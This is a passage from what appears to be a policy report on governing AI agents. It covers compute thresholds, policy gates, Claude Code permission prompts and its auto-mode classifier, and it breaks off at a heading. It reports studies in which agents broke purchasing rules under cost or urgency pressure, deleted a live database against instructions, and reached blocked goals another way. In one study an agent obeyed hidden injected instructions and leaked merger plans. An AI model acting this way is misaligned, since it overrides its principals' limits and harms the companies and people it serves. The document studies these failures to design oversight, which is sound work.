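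OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms in the main training run, but it misses what reinforcement learning adds later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company could also manipulate its model's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

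Revenue is easier to check, since companies already keep accounts, but the threshold is still a political choice. An earlier version of California's bill set it at $100 million for large developers, to spare startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

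Some lawmakers prefer to count spending. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that tests for total spending of $100 million or more over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model. Accountants would then have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost, or of a researcher's salary, belonged to each model.

Regulators could also name the models or companies they want to cover. The European Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A California bill announced in December 2026 would go further, according to Focal News's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would limit the share of compute that the five "fastest-moving"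 AI companies could devote to self-improving AI. A state office would adjust the limits every quarter, which would give its officials a great deal of discretion.

The EU's combination of a threshold and designation is probably the most practical of these options, because officials can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. They have to notice it first, though, and its provider has no duty to notify them. They could hardly overlook a new Claude model, but might easily miss a capable one from a small company.

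## Rule-based gates on AI agents' actions

A compute threshold applies to a whole model, usually before the public has used it. Companies that use AI agents also need controls on individual actions, such as cancelling a booking or paying a supplier. Many now check each action with a policy gate, such as the AWS refund rule.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight. The model produces a request containing the name of the cancellation tool and the booking number. The gate intercepts the request, looks up the booking in the airline's database and applies the rule. If the rule allows the cancellation, the tool runs. If not, the booking stays as it was and the agent gets a message explaining why, so it can try something else. The gate's answer depends on three inputs:

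gate(tool, details of the request, database records) → allow or reject

No language model takes part in this step, which makes the gate a mechanical control.

Programmers often write the rules in a policy language, such as Cedar, from Amazon, or Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and a Cisco gateway among the products that check agents' actions. It also cites a joint advisory in which American and allied cybersecurity agencies recommend checking every action, not only the agent's permissions at the start.

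### Rules in the prompt

An easier alternative to a gate is to write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how well such instructions work. The researchers had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner cartridge supplier. Three suppliers charged $2,800 to $3,100. The other two charged $5,200 and $5,800 and delivered more slowly, but only they had the environmental certificate that a state regulation covered. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what the assistant knew about fines, and ran each combination 25 times.

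| Share of runs in which the model chose a certified supplier | Regulation "requires" it, no fine mentioned | Regulation "requires" it, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Mentioning a small fine made several models less likely to follow the rule. The fine was $2,400, equal to what the company saved by choosing the cheapest supplier over the cheapest certified one, and the prompt described an audit as unlikely. Some models seem to have treated the fine as a risk worth taking.

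Other context in the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt included a board policy of cutting costs, five models chose a certified supplier in at most 4% of runs, however large the fine. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's rate from 8% to 92%. An employee's claim to be in a hurry was the most damaging message. With neutral wording and a small fine, it lowered every model's rate to 9% or less, and only Qwen's fully recovered when the researchers added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked.

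Across all the basic tests, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures understate how law-abiding the models are, because in a third of the tests the prompt said the regulation was not mandatory. The tests whose prompts used the word "requires" are a fairer measure. In those tests, nine of the 12 models still chose a certified supplier in at least 84% of runs when the prompt mentioned a small fine.

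In 96% of the violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning. It had usually not overlooked the rule, so stating it more clearly might not have helped. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that companies have to check every transaction. A gate could check the price and the supplier's certificate, and an employee's deadline would not affect the result. The company would still have to decide whether a manager may authorise an exception.

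### The airline experiment

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such gates. It uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which one model plays the agent and another plays the customer. The agent has a written policy that forbids many cancellations, among other things. But the cancellation tool carries out any correctly formatted request, so only the agent's judgment can prevent a forbidden cancellation. At the end of each conversation, the benchmark checks whether the airline's database is in the right state.

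Without gates, GPT-4o mini, an older budget model, succeeded in 74 of 250 trials (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, no tool had reported an error. In those cases the database was wrong, but a manager watching the conversation would have seen nothing unusual, and the agent might have told the customer that everything was fine.

The researchers then added four gates, each a short piece of code. They later pooled the rejections from several runs and checked each one against the correct solution to the task. A rejection counted as right if the correct solution also avoided the blocked action.

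| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is ineligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read first | Changing a record that the agent has not looked up in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags, or removing them | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

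With the four gates, success rose to 42.0%. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 750 new trials per condition and got almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent. Its chance of succeeding in five trials out of five rose from 8% to 26%, which matters because a real customer gets only one trial.

### Where the gain came from

If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they blocked something. It did. In the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, success rose by 19.2 percentage points. In the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could easily be chance. Weighting each figure by its share of the 50 tasks gives the overall gain:

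0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4 points

About 10 of the 12.4 points therefore came from tasks where the gates fired.

GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. This result is less certain because the researchers did not repeat it, and the true gain could plausibly be between 0.4 and 20.8 points. But the gates fired in 43 of 250 trials, so the model was still attempting forbidden changes.

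In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on the same airline tasks with more rules and three models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with the rules. Success rose by 31.1 points where the software blocked at least one action, but did not change on average where it blocked nothing. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may attempt fewer forbidden actions.

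Success rates can also miss the rule violations that gates are meant to prevent, because the benchmark mostly checks the final result. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 ungated trials in the benchmark's retail part in which the agent broke a rule by looking up product information before confirming who the customer was. Thirteen of those trials still got full marks.

The baggage gate's rule was wrong. It rejected 40 changes that the correct solution required, and it would reject them again every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on a similar system, states that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing rules on scenarios written by someone other than the rules' author. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the improvement, but when they removed it from a set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points. The evidence that the cancellation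 gate was accurate is therefore much better than the evidence that it produced most of the gain.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks. The rejection messages told the agent what it had done wrong, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

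Gates also add little where tools already check requests. In the retail part of the benchmark, the cancellation tool rejects orders that are no longer "pending", such as those that have shipped. The success rate there was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be chance, and a programming mistake in the gates accounted for much of it.

### Turning a policy into code

The cancellation gate nearly fits the first of the three hypotheses, that a mechanical control removes discretion, because the agent can no longer make an exception for a persuasive customer. But somebody had to turn the airline's written policy into code, and different translators produce different rules.

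*NOMOS* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to translate a policy into rules. A small model running on the company's own computers turned the airline policy into 10 rules. A larger model produced 15, of which 14 passed an automatic check. Agents succeeded about equally often under both sets, but the sets may still block different actions, so a customer could get a cancellation under one and not the other.

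Even a careful translation can change a rule. The airline's policy tells agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. In the version Palumbo and colleagues used, the software looks for a confirmation anywhere in the customer's earlier messages and does not tie it to a particular booking, so a customer who agreed to one change could satisfy the rule for another. The researchers warn that a translator may leave out a clause or add a rule that isn't in the policy, and they check for both before using the rules.

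Most of the work may lie in this preparation. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) reports a test of automated business approvals in which a simple program got all 1,700 reviews right once it had the policy and the facts in a form it could use. Language models given the same material made some mistakes, including approving a case that lacked a required data-processing agreement. The perfect score shows that the final step needs no judgment, but deciding what the program should read had already required it.

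### What the records can settle

A gate works only if the data it reads shows whether a rule has been met. A booking record shows whether a passenger has already taken one of the flights, but not whether the customer deserves sympathy. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle policies that need legal interpretation or human judgment. Baracaldo gives a similar contrast from content moderation, where software can reliably block a list of forbidden words but has no fixed test for hateful speech.

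One way to deal with this is to divide the work, as in *Think Before You Act* (2026), where code checks whatever can be verified from the records and a second model judges the rest.

Gates are most useful when the record contradicts what someone tells the agent. In one of the airline tasks, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the cancellation gate handled the task correctly in all 16 trials, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16. The gate took the booking time from the database, so the false information didn't affect its decision.

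The same policy contains a condition that can't be checked against an airline database. A customer with travel insurance can cancel because of illness or bad weather, but not because of a change of plans. The software that Palumbo and colleagues built takes the reason from the conversation, so a customer who falsely claims to be ill will pass the check, and an honest one who describes the problem vaguely may not. The result depends on what the customer says, much as the scores in Allegheny County depended partly on what workers entered.

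Palumbo and colleagues prove that their software enforces its rules, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. Because the proof assumes that the facts are accurate, it cannot be used to establish, for example, that a customer was ill.

### When a gate fails or says no

Someone also has to decide what happens if a gate breaks down, for example because a record is missing. In the airline experiment, the software logged the error and let the action go ahead. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate requests. This is sensible in an experiment, but in a real airline it would leave the decision to the model whenever the gate broke down.

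Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that where regulators require guarantees, the only acceptable default when a fault occurs is to block the action. Joshi and colleagues built their system that way. A customer with a valid request then has to wait until somebody fixes the fault, so companies need staff who can take over.

After a gate rejects an action, the model regains some discretion because it chooses what to do next. It may look up missing information, offer the customer something else or hand the case to a person. The agent still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline trials where Palumbo and colleagues' software blocked an action. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, however, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. Agents also sometimes reach a blocked goal another way.

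The rejection message can influence that choice. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a group of agents that research the side effects of medicines and need approval before they query a government database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, and their answers were just as accurate with enforcement. But the rejection message told them to keep asking for approval until they got it, and they always got it. The researchers designed this to test whether agents could follow several steps. A company that copied the design would have a record of approval for every query, even if nobody had considered whether the query was a good idea.

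### Rules about whole sequences

A gate that checks one action at a time will miss some violations. An agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send emails, and each is harmless alone. But if it reads a confidential file and then emails someone outside the company, it may have leaked the contents. Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose rules that depend on everything the agent has done so far. One of their examples blocks certain agents from acting outside the company until the record shows a person's approval.

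To test a rule against leaks, Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a document containing hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider. When the agent had only a written instruction not to leak data, it sent the plans in all five trials. When software tracked what the agent had read and blocked the email, no plans got out.

Sequence rules can also stop a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on a larger benchmark of such attacks. The stricter one blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. The looser one allows some of these actions if the user asked for them and the details come from a trusted source.

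| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Looser rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| Stricter rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The looser rules stopped nearly as many attacks as the stricter ones and let the agent finish almost twice as many ordinary tasks, though still a quarter fewer than with no rules. The person who writes these rules makes a business judgment for every later case about how much lost work the company should accept to prevent an attack.

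Kaptein and colleagues would make the trade-off more explicit by giving each rule a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the action is to violate it. The software combines the scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

combined score = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × …

If three rules each give an action a score of 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.49. A company that blocks everything above 0.4 would stop this action, although each rule's score is only half the limit. Managers who add rules one at a time could end up with a much stricter system than they intended.

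The company chooses the limit, and the scores are less exact than they look. In the product sold by Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, the scores are ratings of how serious a concern is, because nobody yet has enough data to turn them into probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, so it is unclear how well companies would set these limits.

### Duties and waivers

Most policy languages can only allow or forbid actions, but an organisation's rules often attach duties to the actions they allow. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes payments for a company. It may make a high-value payment only with approval from a named treasury authority. Making the payment creates an obligation to report it to the US government within 15 days, but a dispensation cancels that obligation if the other party belongs to an exempt category. Their system can express all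 of these rules, and it also specifies which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

The software always records the obligation to report and tracks the deadline. It raises an alert if the report is late, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will send it. Whoever puts a customer in the exempt category decides that nobody has to report the payment.

Joshi and colleagues hope to prevent "authority creep". A company starts with a cautious pilot in which staff confirm most of an agent's actions, then gradually removes confirmations and raises limits until the agent has far more power than anybody decided to give it. If a limit is part of the written policy, somebody must authorise raising it, and the change leaves a record. This would make one form of hidden discretion easier to see. The researchers have built a prototype and measured its speed, but have not tested whether it prevents authority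 creep in a real company.

Emergencies need a different kind of exception. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" rules in hospitals, which let an emergency doctor open the records of a patient who is normally in someone else's care. Refusing access could kill the patient, so the system has to grant it without first verifying the emergency, and any review happens afterward.

### Sending cases to a person

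Many designers let the software ask a human instead of allowing or rejecting every action itself. In Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya's *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), the software rejects an action if any rule forbids it. It sends the action to a reviewer if a rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing or if no rule covers the action. It allows everything else. Some actions always need a reviewer's consent, such as installing new software on a company's live systems, even if the agent has supplied the test results and a plan for undoing the change.

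The researchers compared this system with human judgment on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people with relevant experience judged the cases separately, and both would have allowed 80, reviewed 20 and rejected 50. They agreed on every case, which suggests the cases were clearer than many real ones.

| | Matched the humans | Cases sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 20 |
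| VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar (each) | 80.0% | 50 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | 97.3% | 24 |

None of the systems allowed an action that the humans would have stopped. But each of the three rule-based systems flagged for review 30 cases that the humans would have allowed outright, making the review queue two and a half times as long as necessary.

The rules were at fault, not the software that applied them. Before the human judges saw the cases, the researchers wrote down the answers they expected, and they too marked those 30 for review. They were more cautious than the judges, and all three systems reproduced that caution. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest writing more specific rules so that low-risk cases can go through automatically.

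A long queue also encourages reviewers to take shortcuts. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat human approval as another step in the agent's work that can fail, and argue that designers should decide which cases need it and what the reviewer sees. If a reviewer has five minutes for each of the 20 cases that need attention, adding 30 that don't would leave two minutes per case.

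## Permission prompts in Claude Code: approvals, allow-rules and a classifier

A gate that sends cases to a person helps only if the person looks at them. Some of the best data on whether people do comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally needed the user's approval for most of its actions. To fix a bug, for example, it edits the project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Some commands can delete files permanently or send data elsewhere, and the finished code may show no sign of it.

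### One question per command

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default, which required the agent to ask for approval before changing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction that the computer carries out directly).

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks a developer for permission to run a project's tests, showing the command and a short description. The developer can approve, refuse, or approve and tell the software not to ask again about commands of that kind. The last option saves an allow-rule, which applies to later sessions in the same project. Users can also write allow-rules themselves, as well as rules that always block an action or always require a prompt. The software checks the blocking rules first, then the prompting rules, then the allow-rules, and applies the first one that matches.

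Allow-rules are mechanical because the software only compares a command with a saved pattern. Judgment was supposed to come from the person answering the prompt, who knew the task and could see the actual command.

### Approving almost everything

Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

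A high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. Most prompts are probably for routine commands such as running tests, and a developer who read every one might still approve 97% of them. Users clearly do not approve everything the agent shows them, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. That rate is not directly comparable with the rate for permission prompts, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a test command does.

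Surveys give more direct evidence of carelessness. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions, with 61% saying they often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

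Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts.

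These developers seem to use most of their judgment to decide whether the agent is doing the right job. Their most common reason for stepping in was that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Checking the plan and the finished code is a good way to find bugs, but it may not show whether the agent copied a password along the way.

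For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About 48% of those who answered the questions on prompts said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which researchers call approval fatigue. The true share may be higher because these are self-reports. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

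Even an attentive user may not learn much from a prompt, because it shows a command but not its effects. A short command can start a long program that the prompt does not display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had contained too little information for them to judge the request.

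### Rules that allow almost anything

Many users avoided permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% of active users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can do almost anything a command can. Only 1–2% had just narrower rules. 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the permission checks.

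An allow-rule turns judgments about particular commands into a judgment about a whole category. Suppose the agent asks a developer 40 times in one morning for permission to run a small Python program, and all 40 programs are harmless. If she then writes a rule that allows Python, it covers every Python program the agent writes from then on, including those it writes while she is away. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only mean that the person is tired of being asked.

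This is an unusual displacement of discretion, because the control was meant to make people use their judgment. They used it earlier instead, when they had less information and made one choice for thousands of actions. The share of users with an allow-rule grew by about five percentage points every five weeks, which suggests people were reacting to the prompts. The growth could also come from better models, which can work alone for longer and so make interruptions more annoying.

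In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points less of an agent's overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than a model that reviewed the actions. The study had 113 participants without software backgrounds, who each supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The rules covered four kinds of consequence, such as spending money, on the idea that people might do better with these than with rules about technical commands.

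The rules themselves let through few of the overreaching actions. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. They usually said yes when asked, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

Fixed rules also cannot express much of what developers want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions developers write for Claude Code in ordinary English with the tool's built-in controls. It estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions, and the true figure is probably lower. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets" (never save passwords or similar data in the project's history), because a pattern does not check a file's contents.

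### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic wanted to replace most prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether each action should go ahead. To compare it with people, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the one the agent had proposed. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

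The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a company had used both checks, it would have stopped only six more commands than with the classifier alone.

Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue can explain that fall, but not why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Perhaps they did not understand the commands, or had stopped reading prompts long before they joined the study.

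They may also not have cared much, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. A developer with a month of unsaved work would presumably look harder, so 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on something they value. But their real figure would have to be several times higher to come near the classifier's.

Yan's participants compared much better with a model. Those asked to approve every action blocked about six points more overreach than the automated reviewer, although the difference could be chance. They made only 18 decisions and read descriptions of familiar things, such as emails and purchases. People may be reasonable reviewers when the questions are few and easy to understand.

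Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

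### A model as the reviewer

The classifier, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Users can switch back to prompts, and anyone who had already chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to change. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the usual starting mode on every plan. Organisations with the settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval.

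An action goes through the following steps, with a few exceptions.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rules | If a saved rule matches, the software blocks the action, asks the user or allows it |
| 2. Routine work | The software allows reading, and editing files in the project |
| 3. Classifier | A model judges everything else |
| 4. After a block | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way |
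| 5. Repeated blocks | After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software goes back to asking the user |

Step 1 ignores the very broad allow-rules while auto mode is on. The developer who allowed all Python programs therefore has them checked again without changing her settings.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. If the classifier returns no verdict, the software blocks the action, whereas the gates in the airline experiment let actions through when they failed.

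The classifier's own rules are written in ordinary English, and Anthropic's configuration guide divides them into two main kinds. Rules of the first kind always block an action, whatever the user says. The built-in example is sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, and an organisation can add others. Rules of the second kind block an action unless an exception applies or the user has clearly asked for that exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite the project's shared history if the user asks for that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo".

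Only the fixed rules are still mechanical. Between them, a classifier model has to judge how risky an action is and whether the user agreed to it, which lawyers would call applying a standard. Some of the user's discretion has passed to the model, and some to the people who write its instructions. Anthropic supplies a fixed template and more than 20 default rules on what to block. Administrators and users can add rules and list the websites, storage and other systems that the classifier should trust. An administrator who adds one line about a trusted storage service affects every later decision about sending data there, much as the designers of the Dutch student grants system affected later decisions by how they interpreted the rules on travel expenses.

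Developers can also add personal exceptions to the second kind of rule, so an organisation that wants a limit to apply to everyone has to put it in the fixed rules, which the software checks first.

### What the classifier gets wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that tends towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage has the model reason about the case before giving a final answer.

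| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 from Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is an overreach, then out of 10,000 actions the full classifier would let through about two of the ten overreaches and wrongly block about 40 ordinary actions. The first stage alone would let through fewer than one overreach on average but block about 850 ordinary actions. Anthropic chose, for all its users, to accept more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

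The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

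Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks created by the safety company Apollo Research then fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than the well-meant overreach in the sample of 52, so this drop does not show how far the 17% has fallen.

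Wrong blocks usually do less harm, because the agent can try something else. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions from mid-May 2026 included at least one block, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site about companies that use auto mode.

Whether the classifier makes a user safer depends on how closely they checked commands before. It is clearly an improvement for the quarter of sessions that used to start without checks. In March, Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for someone who read every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

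### Who answers for a wrong approval?

Suppose the classifier allows the agent to delete a database that several teams share. With prompts, the company would at least know who had clicked "yes" and could ask them why. They might say they were clicking through prompts and didn't read that one. Their approval would make them easy to blame, but it wouldn't mean they were really in control, any more than an official is in control when they approve whatever a computer proposes.

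In auto mode, nobody approved that particular deletion. The developer made a vague request, an administrator may have described the database too loosely, and Anthropic built the classifier and wrote most of its rules. This is the problem of many hands, because each can point to a decision that somebody else made.

The engineers Vorwerck interviewed still accept responsibility for what their agents do. Chad Kunsman at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set the classifier not to approve emails and other messages to people.

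These engineers decide which work needs a person, so an employer can reasonably ask them to justify that decision. That is harder to ask of a developer who got auto mode by default and has never opened the settings. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so a developer also has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

An employer investigating the deletion would have trouble finding out why the classifier allowed it. Claude Code lists blocked actions for the user to review, usually with the name of the rule, but that list omits actions the classifier wrongly allowed. The session's history may show that the agent deleted the database. But in the design Anthropic described in March, most actions pass the quick first check, which gives no reasons, so there may be no explanation. Many teams would also lack a good record of the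 action, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Anthropic is best placed to correct a mistake the classifier keeps making, because it can change the default rules for everyone. It has also published the classifier's miss rates, which is more than many companies do, but this transparency does not make it answerable to anyone for a particular wrong approval. Its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", which leaves users to decide when to rely on it. Whether Anthropic would have to pay for a deleted database depends on its contracts and on the courts.

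A company can keep a named person responsible for the actions it worries about most by writing rules that always require a prompt, for example before the agent changes a live system, and leaving the rest to the classifier. The developer would then see a few prompts a week instead of hundreds a day. Fewer prompts may not be enough, given how many dangerous commands the testers approved early in their sessions. The prompt would also have to state the consequence in plain words, such as which database the command will delete and whether anyone can restore it.

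## Finding the weak points of a rule layer before it is deployed

A company can find out before launch where people will use judgment around its rules. Somebody has to supply every fact that the software checks, and it is usually easy to work out who.

### An invented refund agent

A hypothetical online shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month and has an AI agent handle them. Software checks three entries before the agent can pay. The customer's identity must be marked "verified", the reason code must be one that qualifies, such as "damaged" or "not delivered", and the amount must be $500 or less. Larger refunds go to staff.

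A support worker or the agent marks the customer as verified, and the agent picks the reason code based on what the customer writes. A manager sets the limit, and a few staff clear the queue.

| Where judgment enters | Prediction | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Staff or the agent accept thin evidence | A second team rechecks a random sample | The team finds good evidence in nearly every case |
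| Reason code | "Damaged" becomes more common after launch | Compare each code's share before and after | No change, or the same change in phone refunds, which the rules don't cover |
| Limit | Refunds pile up just below $500 | Look for clustering | The same pile existed before launch |
| Queue | Similar cases get different answers | Compare reviewers who get cases at random | Their rates differ no more than chance would explain |
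| Exceptions | More money bypasses the rules each month | Track open exceptions and the sums they let through | Both stay flat |
| Rule-writing | Some rules mostly stop valid requests | Check a sample of each rule's rejections and referrals | Most of them are right for every rule |

Several of these tests need figures from before the launch, so the shop should start collecting them a few months ahead. It can also run the rules in the background while staff keep making the decisions. That would expose an imprecise rule, but not clustering or a drift in reason codes, because nobody has an incentive to adjust an entry until money depends on it.

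### Identity and reason codes

Suppose a customer has lost access to the email address on the account. A support worker could insist on a card number or accept a name and postcode. If the shop has not defined "verified", whoever is handling the request decides, and will probably accept weaker proof when the customer is angry or many chats are waiting.

To check this, a second team should judge a random sample from the original messages, without seeing the first answers. For reason codes, the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Suppose the team disagrees with 30 of 200 codes. If 15 cases were wrongly coded "damaged" and 15 should have been coded "damaged" but weren't, the category is probably just vague. If 27 of the 30 were coded "damaged" when the photo showed nothing wrong, somebody is choosing that code because it pays.

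Codes can also hide people's real reasons. Hospital software has long interrupted doctors with alerts and prompted them for a reason when they override one. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times, and most often chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" from a short list. In free-text comments, however, some disagreed with the recommendation, thought another doctor should handle it, or complained that it disrupted their work. The only option on the list for these reasons was "other".

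### The limit

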